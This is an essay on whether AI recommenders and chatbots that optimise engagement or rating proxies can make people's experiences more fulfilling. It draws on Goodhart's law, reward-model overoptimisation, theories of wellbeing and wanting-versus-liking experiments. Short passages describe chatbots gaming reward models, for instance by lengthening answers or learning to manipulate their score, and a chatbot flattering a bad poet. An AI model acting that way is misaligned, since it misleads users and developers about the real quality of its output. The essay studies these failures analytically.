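# Engagement, satisfaction and wellbeing: whether AI can make people's experiences more fulfilling when it optimises a proxy

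## The hopeful claim and the problem of measuring it

AI systems pick much of what people now watch, read and hear, and have begun to make some of it. A recommender system ranks existing items, such as films, songs or short videos, and shows a user the top few. A chatbot writes something new for each user. Companies tune both using things they can count. Engagement metrics measure use, such as clicks, watch time, session length, replies and return visits. Satisfaction metrics record a user's verdict, such as a thumbs-up, star rating or survey answer. Neither is the same as wellbeing, which is how well a person's life goes for that person. Philosophers disagree about what wellbeing consists in, and companies cannot measure it directly from server logs.

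A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for the thing someone actually wants. Clicks, hours and ratings may be decent proxies for wellbeing as long as nobody is trying to raise them, but it is much less clear whether they stay decent once a capable AI system works to do so.

### The case for hope

Mass media suit individuals poorly. A broadcaster choosing a film for Saturday evening has to please millions at once, and a studio needs an audience large enough to pay for the production, so tastes that few people share go unserved. A feed matches people to items better, but its data about them is mostly taps and pauses, and it can only offer what somebody has already uploaded.

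Suppose a person has told an AI which books stayed with them, which evenings they regretted, how good their Spanish is, and that their father died in March. The AI can search every film in the archive, and where nothing fits, it can write a story or compose a piece of music cheaply enough to make it for one person. It can ask afterwards how it went. In a week when the person has energy, it might suggest a difficult novel, in a bad week a silly comedy, and on some evenings a phone call to a friend. A well-read friend already does this for a handful of people. The hopeful claim is that an AI could do it for anyone, and do it better than mass media or today's feeds. Most of the trouble lies in what companies will actually train such a system to do, which this claim doesn't address.

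Many people already use AI for entertainment. *AI as Entertainment* (Kommers and Holtzman, 2026) cites an estimate that 20 to 28 million people a month use Character.AI, a service for talking with imitated or invented characters. It also cites a 2025 survey of 1,060 American teenagers, in which 73% had tried an AI companion. The most common reason they gave, at 30%, was that it is entertaining.

Researchers have little to offer these users as a goal. Kommers and Holtzman sorted a sample of existing AI tests and found many for the benefits of intelligence and many for cultural harms such as bias, but hardly any for cultural benefits. They say the field lacks a "shared language for a positive vision of cultural AI". They call their sorting a rough sketch, so the exact balance deserves little weight, but the gap is plausible because it is easier to agree that a story should not be racist than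 to agree on what would make it worth someone's time.

They propose "thick entertainment", a phrase adapted from the anthropologist Clifford Geertz, which would judge a work by its part in how people make sense of their lives, form an identity and connect with others. Among the qualities they mention are friction and ambiguity, which software designers normally try to remove. As evidence that people will choose demanding work, they point to *Adolescence*, a 2025 series about a 13-year-old accused of murder. Each episode was filmed in a single take, and the series became one of Netflix's most viewed shows of the year. One hit is weak evidence of what most people usually choose, but it counts against the view that audiences only want undemanding work.

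Kommers and Holtzman also raise an objection to the hopeful claim. If everyone gets stories fitted to themselves, people may lose a common stock of stories and each find meaning in ones that few others know. They call this a major challenge to their position, and they reply that designers should build systems sensitive to such effects, which doesn't really answer it. Part of the pleasure of a series is that one's colleagues have seen it too. A good personal AI would have to take that into account and sometimes recommend what everybody else is watching.

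The more immediate difficulty is that Kommers and Holtzman decline to define thickness, so an engineer has no number to train on. They argue that engagement prevailed at social media companies partly because it is much easier to measure than meaning.

### How a system comes to optimise a proxy

A recommender model learns from records of past behaviour to predict some signal, such as the probability that a given user will click on a given video. The system then computes that prediction for each candidate and shows the ones that score highest. Real systems usually predict several signals and combine them in a weighted sum. The marketing trade publication PPC Land reported that the social network X released the code of its new ranking system in January 2026, and that the model predicts the probabilities of 15 actions. These include liking, replying to, sharing and dwelling on a post, as well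 as negative ones such as muting or blocking its author.

The choice of signals matters a good deal. When Twitter (now X) published an earlier version of its algorithm, an analysis from the Knight First Amendment Institute noted with approval that the formula did not appear to use dwell time, which is how long people pause on a post. The 2026 code does include it. People pause to look at things they don't want to see more of, such as a car crash, and a feed that optimises for pauses will show them more of those things.

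Chatbots go through a similar process, except that they generate the candidates themselves. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers start with a base model that has learned to continue text. Human annotators judge its answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict those judgements. The developers then train the chatbot to produce answers with a high predicted reward. The reward model is always somewhat wrong, because the data are limited and the annotators have biases. To limit the damage from these errors, the developers add a penalty that keeps the chatbot from drifting too far from the base model.

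Psychologists distinguish wanting something, a motivational pull that can be strong without pleasure, from liking it, the pleasure of having it. A reflective preference is one that a person endorses after thinking it over. It can be about the person's own desires, such as a wish to care less about celebrity gossip. A click mostly measures wanting, while a thumbs-up straight after a song comes closer to measuring liking. Neither gives the user much chance to reflect. Using the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's terms, Kommers and Holtzman similarly say that views and likes reveal the preferences of the "experiencing self", which lives through the moment, and leave out the "remembering self", which looks back on it.

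### Goodhart's law and its four variants

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart remarked, about monetary policy, that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern used the better-known wording in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an article on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) credits Keith Hoskin with this wording and Strathern with popularising it.

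This slogan lumps together failures with different causes and remedies. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four kinds, which often occur together. In each, the damage depends on proxy pressure, meaning how strongly the system selects for high values of the proxy.

Regressional Goodhart occurs when selecting for a high score on a measure also selects for errors that happen to raise the score. A film service that recommends whatever has the highest predicted rating will pick good films, but also films whose predicted rating happens to be too high. As the predicted rating rises, both the film's quality and the size of the overestimate tend to increase. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this variant unavoidable for any inexact measure.

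Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation selects cases outside the range in which the proxy worked. Among people who play music for one to three hours a day, more hours may well go with more enjoyment. But a system that pushes for the longest listening times will select people who fall asleep with the player running, and their hours don't indicate enjoyment. Data on typical listeners would not have revealed this problem. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that this kind of failure is harder to anticipate than simple bad luck because the behaviour changes sharply as the optimisation gets stronger.

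An example of causal Goodhart is a video platform that shortens every video to eight seconds because viewers who finish a video tend to have liked it. Completion rates rise sharply, but viewers like the videos no more than before, because liking a video was what made people finish it and the platform has raised completion without making the videos more likeable. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) describe the same problem for chatbots in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. If informative answers tend to be long, a reward model may learn to use length as a sign of quality, and optimisation then produces longer answers that are no better.

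Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with its own aims. If a streaming service pays musicians per play, some will split their albums into very short tracks, and fraudsters will use bots to play them. The same can happen inside a single AI system if the model learns to manipulate its score. Gao and colleagues thought the models in their 2022 experiments were too weak to do this, and warned that their results might not hold for stronger ones.

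### How much a noisy score costs

An imperfect proxy can still be useful under optimisation pressure, though Goodhart's law can give the opposite impression. Suppose a service can choose one of 1,000 films for a person. Let V be how good each film would really be for them, e the error in the service's score, and U = V + e the score itself. V and e are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

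A film chosen blindly has an expected V of 0. Someone with perfect knowledge would choose the best of the 1,000, which has a V of about 3.2 on average. The service instead chooses the film with the highest U. U is the sum of two independent standard normals, so its standard deviation is √2, and the highest of 1,000 scores averages about 3.24 × 1.41, or 4.6. Value and error have the same spread, so on average each accounts for half of any score. The expected V of the chosen film is therefore about 2.3.

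So the user loses 0.9 to the error but is still far better off than if the service had chosen at random. Anyone who took the score at face value would expect 4.6 and be disappointed. *Embedded Agency* calls this the easiest form of Goodhart to beat, and its remedy is to apply Bayes' rule, which here means halving every score. Halving corrects the forecast but leaves the same film on top, so the service needs a better measurement to make a better choice.

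Majka and El-Mhamdi derive the general formula for normal distributions. If a is the variance of V, b the variance of e and c their covariance, then among items with a score above a high threshold m, the expected V is about m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c). When a = b = 1 and c = 0, this is m/2, as found above. In this situation, which they call benign, the correlation between score and value fades towards zero among the very top scores, but the expected value keeps rising as selection gets stronger.

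The formula can also give a negative factor, which they rule out by assuming that V varies more than e. Suppose instead that the error varies more than the value and is negatively correlated with it. This might happen with videos that enrage people, where the same quality raises the predicted clicks and lowers what the viewer gets out of watching. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the factor is −0.25, so further selection makes the outcome worse.

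### When the gain vanishes

All this assumed that errors have thin tails. Under a normal distribution, values become rare very quickly as they get more extreme. Thomas and Kwa (2023) note in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* that fewer than 1% of the draws that reach 4 standard deviations also reach 5. A very high sum is therefore most likely to come from a fairly high V together with a fairly high e.

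A heavy-tailed distribution falls off more slowly than any exponential curve, so an enormous value is not much rarer than a large one. Most of a service's errors might be small, but occasionally a video has a thumbnail so provocative that the prediction is far too high. A very high score then most likely comes from a huge error on an ordinary video. As the service selects harder for high scores, it picks videos with bigger errors, and their V drifts back to its average.

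Kwa and colleagues prove this under the following conditions:

- V and e are independent, and V has a finite mean.
- e is subexponential, which is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed. Roughly, when the sum of two such errors is very large, a single huge error is nearly always responsible.
- The tail of V is thinner than the tail of e by more than a linear factor. Formally, t^p × P(V > t) / P(e > t) goes to 0 as t grows, for some p > 1.

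The expected V of items with U above t then tends to the overall average of V, which is no better than choosing at random. They also prove that the expected V grows without bound if e is independent of V and has a tail thinner than any exponential, and V has a finite mean and no upper limit.

In the last column of the film example, the error comes from a Cauchy distribution of scale 1 instead of a normal distribution. The Cauchy distribution is also bell-shaped, but its tails are so fat that about 1 in 1,000 draws gives an error above 300.

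| Films to choose from | V of the best film | V of the top-scoring film, normal error | V of the top-scoring film, Cauchy error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.3 | less than 0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 3.4 | practically 0 |

If the error in the score follows a Cauchy distribution, the service does its user more good by choosing from ten films than from a million. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) draw a rough rule from a related case, where the goal is bounded and the error follows a power law. If the score and the goal correlate at 0.9, selection should be no narrower than about the top 49%. Safely selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. Feeds select far less than 1% of the posts available to them.

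The same mathematics can also support the hopeful claim. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that when value and error both follow power laws and value has the fatter tail, the very highest scores are an excellent guide to value. Experiences may fit this pattern, since most films are forgettable and a few books change a life. If those few are valuable enough compared with the errors in the score, strong selection will find them. Majka and El-Mhamdi call for studies of how often heavy tails occur in real applications, which seems right, since much of this argument depends on the answer.

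The weakest assumption in these theorems is independence. A reader who reviewed Thomas and Kwa's post found it implausible, since the usual worry is that a proxy works in ordinary circumstances and breaks down in unusual ones, which is nothing like random noise. Feeds that change what their users want may tie the error to the value in yet another way. Kwa and colleagues grant that independence probably fails in practice, and they give an example of how much this matters. Let V be standard normal, and let the score be exact for every film with V below −1 or above 1, while middling films get a normal error with a standard deviation of 2. The error is unbiased and has thin tails throughout. Even so, the very highest scores nearly all belong to middling films that got lucky, and the excellent ones never reach the top. (The paper gives the limiting value of V as 0. Working it through gives 1,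 the upper edge of the middling band, but the point stands.)

Some evidence bears on which case applies to chatbots. Kwa and colleagues scored tens of thousands of random or machine-written texts with two open reward models, one small and one medium-sized. The scores mostly looked close to normally distributed, which suggests thin-tailed errors, although this method can miss rare extremes. The theorems alone imply that optimising against such models should be fairly safe. Yet Gao and colleagues had found that optimising hard against small reward models eventually lowers true quality. Kwa and colleagues think the likely explanation is that the errors depend on true quality, because answers with large errors tend to have features that people actively dislike. If that is correct, thin tails should not reassure developers much, and they need to find out which kinds of answers, songs or videos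 get scores that are too high.

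## What would make an experience more fulfilling

A video's score is too high only if it exceeds what the video was really worth to the person watching it. In the film example, that worth was V, and the example worked the same way whatever V consisted of. Philosophers have long disagreed about what such worth consists of, and their answers differ for ordinary evenings in front of a screen as well as for science fiction cases.

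### Three theories of wellbeing

Since Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), philosophers have usually sorted theories of wellbeing into three groups.

Hedonists think pleasure is the only thing that is good for a person in itself, and pain the only thing that is bad. Sumner (1996), in *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics*, states the view a little more broadly, saying that a life goes well for someone when they experience it, or its main ingredients, as agreeable or satisfying. On this view, friendship and knowledge matter because of how they feel. A hedonist running a streaming service would want to know how viewers feel while they watch, and might ask a small sample of them at random moments. She would be much less interested in clicks, which mostly measure wanting.

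Desire theorists think a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. The desire has to be met in fact, so someone who wants a faithful partner and has an unfaithful one is worse off even if they never find out. The simplest version of this theory is much of the reason engagement metrics seem respectable. If people choose what they want, and wellbeing is getting what one wants, a record of people's choices is nearly a record of their wellbeing. But a person can want another video at midnight and also want to have been asleep for an hour, so a desire theorist has to say which desires count.

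Objective-list theorists think that some things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Typical lists include knowledge, friendship, achievement and, usually, pleasure. These theorists would look for evidence outside the app, such as whether a user's Spanish has improved, how often she sees her friends and whether the things she came to believe are true. The obvious worry is that a company that wrote such a list would be deciding what a good life is for millions of strangers, some of whom would not enjoy that life.

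### Mill's competent judges

John Stuart Mill was a hedonist who did not think all pleasures count alike. Critics had called hedonism a doctrine "worthy only of swine", since pigs have pleasures too. Mill, in *Utilitarianism* (1861), replied that pleasures differ in quality as well as quantity, and he gave a test for telling which is better:

1. Find people who have experienced both pleasures and can enjoy both.
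2. Ask which they prefer, leaving aside any feeling that they are morally obliged to prefer it.
3. If all or almost all of them decidedly prefer one, that is the more desirable pleasure.
4. If they would keep it even at the price of more discontent, and would not give it up for any quantity of the other, it is superior in quality.

When the judges disagree about which of two pleasures is better, the majority decides. Mill was confident that they would rank the pleasures of intellect, imagination and moral feeling above those of mere sensation. He considered a pleasure shallow if people would give it up for a better one once they knew both. Someone's contentment with a shallow pleasure proves little, because they may not know the better one. Mill's example is the satisfied fool, who may disagree with Socrates but knows only his own side of the question.

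A video service, for example, could run something like this test by asking viewers who regularly watch and enjoy both short clips and long films which they would rather keep. Ordinary ratings also include people who have only ever tried one kind.

Mill himself raised two objections. The first was that people who know the higher pleasures often choose the lower ones. He put this down to weakness, saying that they take the nearer good while knowing it is worth less, just as people ruin their health while knowing that health matters more. The second was that many people start out with noble enthusiasms and end up lazy and selfish. He answered that they had already lost the capacity for higher pleasures, which he called "a very tender plant", easily killed by lack of time, company or practice.

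This second answer makes the test hard to fail. If someone who has seen hundreds of great films calmly says that she prefers short videos, Mill can reply that she must have lost her capacity to enjoy great films. To be fair to her, he would need a separate check on that capacity, such as whether she still enjoys a great film when a friend takes her to one.

Mill's best evidence is also about whole ways of living. He says no intelligent person would agree to become a fool, however contented. But someone who would never give up novels altogether for any amount of gossip may sensibly prefer gossip tonight. His test therefore supports keeping demanding works in a person's life, but gives little reason to choose them on any particular evening.

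### Nozick's experience machine

Mill ranked pleasures but still held that pleasure was the only thing good in itself. The philosopher Robert Nozick thought this left something out. In *The Experience Machine* (1974), he imagines a device that can give people any experience they like. They float in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains and believe they are writing a great novel or making a friend. Everyone else can plug in too, so nobody has to stay outside to look after others. In his 1989 version, people plug in for life.

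Nozick argues that if only how a life feels from the inside mattered, plugging into the experience machine would give people the best possible life. Most people would refuse, so something else must matter to them. He suggests that people want to do certain things, not merely have the experience of doing them. They also want to be a certain kind of person, and someone in a tank is neither brave nor kind. Finally, they want contact with a reality deeper than anything people have made. In 1989 he added that this contact is important "whether or not we desire it", which puts him closer to the objective-list theorists than to the desire theorists. He points out that few parents would wish their children a very satisfying life in which the friends who praised their art were secretly laughing at it.

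Nozick would call pleasure shallow when it is cut off from how things actually are. A chatbot that tells a bad poet her work is brilliant gives her this kind of pleasure. A film doesn't, because she knows the actors are acting and may learn something true from it. Nozick also thought the machine might be fine "in limited doses", or might even teach people something useful for their real lives. Games and conversations are less like the experience machine than passive viewing is. The philosopher David Chalmers, as quoted in Church Life Journal's *The Experience Machine Thought Experiment Expanded*, notes that people in interactive virtual worlds make real choices and do not just live out a script.

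For decades, many philosophers thought the experience machine decisively refuted hedonism. Then some of them began presenting people with different versions of the thought experiment.

| Version of the question | Who asked it | Share choosing reality |
|---|---|---|
| Would you leave your real life for the machine? | Weijers | 84% |
| You are already in the machine. Outside it, you are in a maximum-security prison. | De Brigard | 13% |
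| You are already in the machine. Outside it, you are a millionaire in Monaco. | De Brigard | 50% |
| A stranger has spent half his life in the machine, where he had far more fun. Where should he live now? | Weijers | about 45% |
| The same stranger would be equally happy in either place. | Rowland | 90% |

In 2010, Felipe De Brigard published experiments whose results he attributed to status quo bias, an unreasonable preference for leaving things as they are. If people cared mainly about reality, half the participants would not have turned it down when it came with a fortune in Monaco. He still holds this view in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), where he also points to users who find meaning in virtual worlds such as Second Life.

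The evidence for the bias is weaker than it looks. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* contrasts the 13% with the large majority who refuse to plug in, without mentioning that reality in that version meant prison. Only 24 people answered that version. People who leave the machine may also lose everyone they know, which is a good reason to stay. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) reports that a critic, Smith, found that this difference between the scenarios can exaggerate the apparent bias. Weijers still thinks some bias remains, and he designed the version with the stranger to reduce it. He concludes that his version gives no strong evidence for or against hedonism.

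In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, Rowland (2017) noticed that Weijers had made life in the machine far more enjoyable than real life, so a person who cares about reality but cares more about pleasure would choose the machine. Rowland made the two lives equally happy, and 73 of his 81 participants chose the real one. The Internet Encyclopedia article says that a serious mistake undermines his study, because participants had no option to call the lives equal. But Rowland also asked for their reasons, and only one of the 73 said that it made no difference. Indifferent participants should also have split about evenly between the two lives.

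A better objection is that choosing reality in Rowland's version means giving up no pleasure. Someone who is 95% sure that only pleasure matters should still choose the real life, in case reality matters too. His result therefore shows that people give reality some weight, and Weijers's suggests that enough pleasure can outweigh it. That seems about right for entertainment too. In another experiment, by Hindriks and Douven, 29% of people accepted an experience machine, but 53% accepted a pill that makes life feel much better without changing what they perceive. The Internet Encyclopedia article treats the pill as a different thought experiment, but an evening of comedy is much more like the pill than the machine.

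### Desires about desires

A desire theorist might decide which desires count by looking at the desires people have about their own desires, such as the wish to care less about celebrity gossip. In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called these second-order desires, to distinguish them from first-order desires such as wanting to watch another video. He was most interested in cases where a person wants a particular desire to be the one that moves them to act.

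Harry Frankfurt compared two drug addicts who both crave the drug and take it. One hates his craving and wants his desire to abstain to win, so when he takes the drug, the craving has in a sense defeated him. The other, whom Frankfurt called a "wanton", has no view about which of his desires should win. Two people who scroll until one in the morning can differ in the same way. One wishes she could stop and the other has never thought about it, but a company that measures satisfaction only by watch time will count them as equally satisfied.

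Frankfurt was writing about free will, so applying his idea to wellbeing takes a further step. The philosopher Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a second-order desire is only one more desire, and that calling it higher does not give it any authority. Frankfurt answered that people can commit themselves decisively to one of their desires. This is reasonable, but it means the authority comes from the commitment. So a vague thought that one ought to read more may deserve very little weight, even though it is also about one's own desires.

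Peter Railton (1986, quoted in Loeb 1995) defines a person's good as what he "would want himself to want" if he were fully and vividly informed about himself and his circumstances, and made no errors in reasoning. Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie is dehydrated but doesn't know it, and milk would make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want water, so water is good for him.

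*Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) quotes the passage in which Railton turns an actual person, A, into an ideally informed one, A+. Railton then deliberately asks what A+ would want A to want, rather than what A+ would want for himself. These can differ. For example, A+ already knows who the murderer is in a detective novel and has no wish to read it, but he may well want A to read it.

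On Railton's account, an evening would be shallow if a fully informed and rational version of the person would have steered them away from it. No company can consult that version of a person, but it can roughly approximate doing so by showing people how they felt after similar evenings before asking what they would like to see more of.

### Whether the informed self has authority

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that Railton's approach is unworkable. To compare two lives, A+ has to know what each is like from the inside, but what some lives are like depends on not knowing about the others. One of Sobel's examples is an Amish person who is unaware of what the wider society offers. Someone who remembers living in many other ways cannot experience her life as she does.

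Sobel considers two ways for A+ to learn what different lives are like. A+ could live them one after another, but then each life would affect how he experienced the next. Or he could live each life with his memory of the others wiped, and get all the memories back at the end. But he would then remember making different judgements in different lives, and may have no way to settle which is his.

Rosati (1995) calls such theories "Ideal Advisor" accounts and also questions the adviser's authority. An adviser needs some character of their own to take in every kind of life, and that character may be very unlike that of the person they are advising. A shy woman could reasonably ask why she should care what someone so different wants for her, even if that person used to be her.

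*Against utilitarianism*, a LessWrong forum outline of Sobel's argument, collects several replies. Stephen Campbell suggests that A+ could compare lives in pairs and produce an imperfect ranking, as people do with ice cream. Anton Tupa thinks A+ could judge a life without taking the viewpoint of the person living it. A commenter there adds that if some informed versions of a person recommend one life and others another, perhaps neither life is better for that person, and that a good theory should allow for this. The philosopher Mark Murphy (1999) suggests that a theory might escape the objections if it required less than full information.

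If we don't require full information, Sobel's difficulty mostly disappears for everyday choices. A woman deciding between a film and an hour of clips has spent many evenings on each, so she can compare them without having lived a very different life, such as an Amish farmer's. Rosati's question is harder to dismiss, because the woman is rested and perhaps a little pleased with herself when she fills in a survey on Sunday morning, but will be neither when she has to sit through the film on Tuesday night.

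The LessWrong page also quotes an argument by David Enoch (2005). People check a watch's battery because the time is a fact independent of the watch. If the watch made it three o'clock by showing three, nobody would need to check. Similarly, if a person's good were whatever she would want after reflection, it would be odd to insist that she reflect carefully. Careful reflection makes more sense as a way to find out something else, such as how her evenings affect her. What she concludes would then be evidence of what is good for her, which better evidence could overrule.

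### Experienced and remembered utility

People reflecting on past evenings rely on memory, which is selective. In *Back to Bentham?*, Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997) distinguished several things that economists had called utility. Decision utility is how much weight an option carries when someone chooses, which is close to what psychologists mean by wanting. Experienced utility is how good or bad each moment feels, added up over time. Remembered utility is how good or bad the person later judges the whole episode to have been.

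Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) showed in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* that people can choose to repeat the more painful of two experiences because of how they remember them. Thirty-two volunteers held one hand in painfully cold water, at 14°C, for 60 seconds. In another trial, they held the other hand in the same water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for 30 more while the water slowly warmed to 15°C, which still hurt. The longer trial included all the pain of the shorter one, plus 30 seconds more. When asked to choose a trial to repeat, 22 of the 32 chose the longer one. The milder ending strongly affected how they remembered it, while the trial's extra length had very little effect.

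The same thing happens in hospitals. Redelmeier and Kahneman (1996) followed 154 patients having colonoscopies, which lasted between 4 and 67 minutes. The length of the procedure was almost unrelated to how bad patients later said it had been. The average of the worst pain and the pain at the end predicted their answers much better, a pattern called the peak-end rule. In a later trial with 682 patients, Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003) had doctors leave the tip of the instrument in place for up to three extra minutes in a randomly chosen half. The extra minutes were unpleasant but less painful than what came before. These patients rated the unpleasantness of the whole experience 4.4 out of 10, against 4.9 for the others, and were somewhat more likely to return for another colonoscopy years later.

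It isn't obvious whether the doctors should have tried to reduce the discomfort patients felt during the test or the discomfort they remembered afterwards. The extra minutes added discomfort, but the patients remembered less of it, and more of them returned for a test that can catch cancer.

A satisfaction metric can reflect how an evening felt at the time or how it seemed afterwards. Random prompts during a session measure the feeling, while a survey at the end mostly measures the memory. A company that trains on the survey could easily raise its ratings by saving the funniest video for last, without changing the evening much.

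### One evening by every standard

Suppose a woman has two free hours after a hard day at work. She could watch short videos or a slow, subtitled film that has been on her list for months. Her enjoyment of the videos would average 6 out of 10 in the first hour and 4 in the second, as she got tired of them, with a best minute of 7 and a last minute of 3. She would find most of the film hard going, and her enjoyment would average 3 in the first hour and 4 over the next 45 minutes. The last 15 minutes would overwhelm her and average 8, with a peak of 9 and a last minute of 8.

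Adding up the scores for each minute gives the videos 600 points (60 × 6 + 60 × 4) and the film 480 (60 × 3 + 45 × 4 + 15 × 8). The peak-end rule gives the videos (7 + 3) / 2 = 5 and the film (9 + 8) / 2 = 8.5.

| Standard | Better evening | What could change the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Decision utility, or the simplest desire theory | Videos, if that is the app she opens | Moving the film to the top of the screen |
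| Experienced utility, or hedonism | Videos, 600 to 480 | Pleasure she gets from the film later on |
| Remembered utility | Film, 8.5 to 5 | A very funny last video |
| Mill's competent judges | Film, as a kind of pleasure | Mill's test may not settle what she should watch tonight |
| Nozick's contact with reality | Neither by much | Videos that she wrongly takes for real events |
| Second-order desires | Film, if she wishes the videos had less pull on her | She may be quite happy to be someone who watches videos |
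| Railton's informed adviser | Videos, if she is exhausted | A free Saturday, when she could give the film her attention |
| Objective list | Film, for what it teaches her | Watching the videos with her sister |

A hedonist can revise the first total to include later effects. The videos are ahead by 120 points, but if the woman thinks about the film now and then over the following years, and this lifts her mood by 4 points for 30 minutes altogether, the totals are equal. No app records those 30 minutes, which may come long after the company has finished measuring. Later losses, such as a bad morning after too little sleep, also count and also go unrecorded.

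Several of these verdicts depend on facts a feed doesn't have. Railton's adviser would need to know how tired she is, and an objective-list theorist would need to know who is on the sofa with her. An AI she talks to could find out both, which is one reason to take the hopeful claim seriously. But it would still need to know which of these standards to use, because they give different verdicts even when all the facts are known.

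### Leaving people's pleasures alone

There is a good case that the film, rather than the videos, needs justifying. Almost everyone who has a theory of wellbeing counts pleasure as part of it, whereas the benefits of a demanding film are speculative. A person who laughs at a cat falling off a sofa has already had something good, and she doesn't need to show that it improved her character.

People's reflective preferences are not obviously more trustworthy than these hedonic preferences, which are for what feels good or attractive in the moment. People tend to answer surveys as a cultivated person would. Mill asked his judges to set aside any sense of duty, but a survey cannot ensure that respondents do so. Reflection can also interfere with enjoyment. Frankfurt (2005) came to describe people's habit of standing back from themselves as a profound threat to their wellbeing, because it disrupts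 "untroubled spontaneity". An app that asks after every session whether the time was well spent encourages this habit, even during an evening off. And in practice, a company would apply the reflective standard using its own idea of what people would want if they were wiser.

These are good arguments against an AI that replaces people's comedies with documentaries. But they don't rule out considering what people want on reflection, because people can reflect and decide that they want lazy evenings, and most do want some. The two kinds of preference conflict only when someone enjoys the videos but, on reflection, would rather not have watched them.

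The arguments also support today's feeds less than one might expect. A system that ranks a million videos by predicted clicks interferes with people's pleasures. It selects strongly for whatever draws people in, which may not be what they enjoy, and it may change what they want. Someone who values momentary pleasure should want companies to measure pleasure rather than clicks.

When a person's considered wish really does conflict with her clicks, neither should automatically take priority. It seems better to see what happens when she acts on the wish. If she keeps saying that she wants demanding films, but is bored and a little resentful each time she watches one, she probably just wants to seem like the sort of person who enjoys them. If she has spent a month on the films and a month on the videos, remembers both fairly, and still wishes on an ordinary day that she were less drawn to the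 videos, she meets Mill's standard for a competent judge, and a company has no good reason to favour her clicks over her wish.

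## Experiments that separate wanting from liking

A person can feel drawn to videos that she doesn't much enjoy. Until the late 1980s, most neuroscientists would have struggled to explain this. They thought dopamine, a chemical that carries signals between brain cells, produced pleasure, and that animals pursued food, sex and drugs for that pleasure. Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson, psychologists at the University of Michigan, thought so too. Berridge recalls in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* that he and his colleagues assumed wanting and liking always went together, until their experiments on rats changed their minds.

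Rats stop working for food when a drug blocks their dopamine, but they might still enjoy food placed in their mouths. Many researchers concluded that the food no longer gave the rats pleasure, partly because of how they measured pleasure. Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, point out that choices, amounts eaten and effort all measure wanting. Researchers who use only these measures have to assume that liking matches wanting, and can't test whether it does.

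### Reading pleasure from a rat's face

Babies lick their lips at a sweet taste and gape at a bitter one on the day they are born. Apes, monkeys and rats react in similar ways. To measure liking in a rat, experimenters run a millilitre of liquid into its mouth through a thin tube over one minute, filming its face from below through a transparent floor. They then watch the video in slow motion, counting tongue protrusions and paw licks as signs of liking, and gapes, chin rubs and flailing forelimbs as signs of disgust. The rat doesn't have to seek or choose anything, so its score doesn't depend on how much it wants the liquid.

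Berridge and Robinson injected 28 rats with a toxin that destroys dopamine cells. Most of them stopped eating and would have starved without tube feeding. The experimenters analysed only the 12 that refused all food for the whole test period, to find out whether liking survives without wanting. These rats showed as many liking reactions to sugar as healthy rats did, and reacted more to a strong solution than to a weak one.

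An earlier study by the same group had left about 15% of the dopamine in place, which may have been enough for pleasure. This time, eight of the 12 rats had lost more than 98% of the dopamine in the neostriatum, a large region involved in movement and reward. Three had lost over 99% both there and in the nucleus accumbens, a smaller region closely tied to reward. Even those three reacted to sugar much as healthy rats do, though three is a very small sample.

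Another worry was that licking and gaping are only reflexes. Rats still do both after surgeons disconnect the forebrain, but they no longer change their reactions to a taste after it is followed by illness. To test whether dopamine-depleted rats could still do this, Berridge and Robinson gave eight of them a new sweet drink, followed by a drug that made them ill. The rats learned to gape at the drink, which suggests that their reactions still reflected an evaluation of the taste.

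Much of this work, though not all, comes from one group and its collaborators. Cannon and Palmiter (2003), in *Reward without Dopamine*, found that mice that cannot make dopamine still preferred sweet water to plain. When a laboratory led by Parker reported that a dopamine blocker gradually reduced liking, the two sides re-examined the finding together and could not reproduce it. People with Parkinson's disease, who have lost much of their dopamine, rate chocolate milkshakes as highly as other people do.

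### Raising wanting alone

If dopamine drives wanting but not liking, extra dopamine should make animals try harder for sugar without enjoying it more. *Hyperdopaminergic mutant mice have higher "wanting" but not "liking" for sweet rewards* (2003) tested this in mice with a mutation that raised dopamine in the gaps between brain cells by about 70%. These mice left the start of a runway sooner than ordinary mice, paused less, resisted distractions better and went more directly to the sweet food at the end. When sugar touched their tongues, they showed no more liking than ordinary mice.

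Berridge and Valenstein ran a current through the lateral hypothalamus of rats, a part of the brain involved in feeding. The rats ate avidly while the current was on, but they showed no more signs of liking than they did without it and, if anything, showed more disgust. In later experiments, researchers stimulated the amygdala whenever a rat encountered a rod that gave it a mild but painful shock. Normal rats avoid such a rod after one or two shocks, but the stimulated rats kept coming back to touch it and even climbed over a barrier to reach it.

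Morphine and the sedative diazepam, by contrast, make rats eat more and also show more liking. Hunger does the same. This partly supports the hopeful claim about AI. Something that raises liking usually raises wanting too, so people will probably return to a service that makes their evenings more enjoyable. But people may also come back more often without enjoying their evenings more, so the company can't tell from its visitor numbers whether their evenings have improved.

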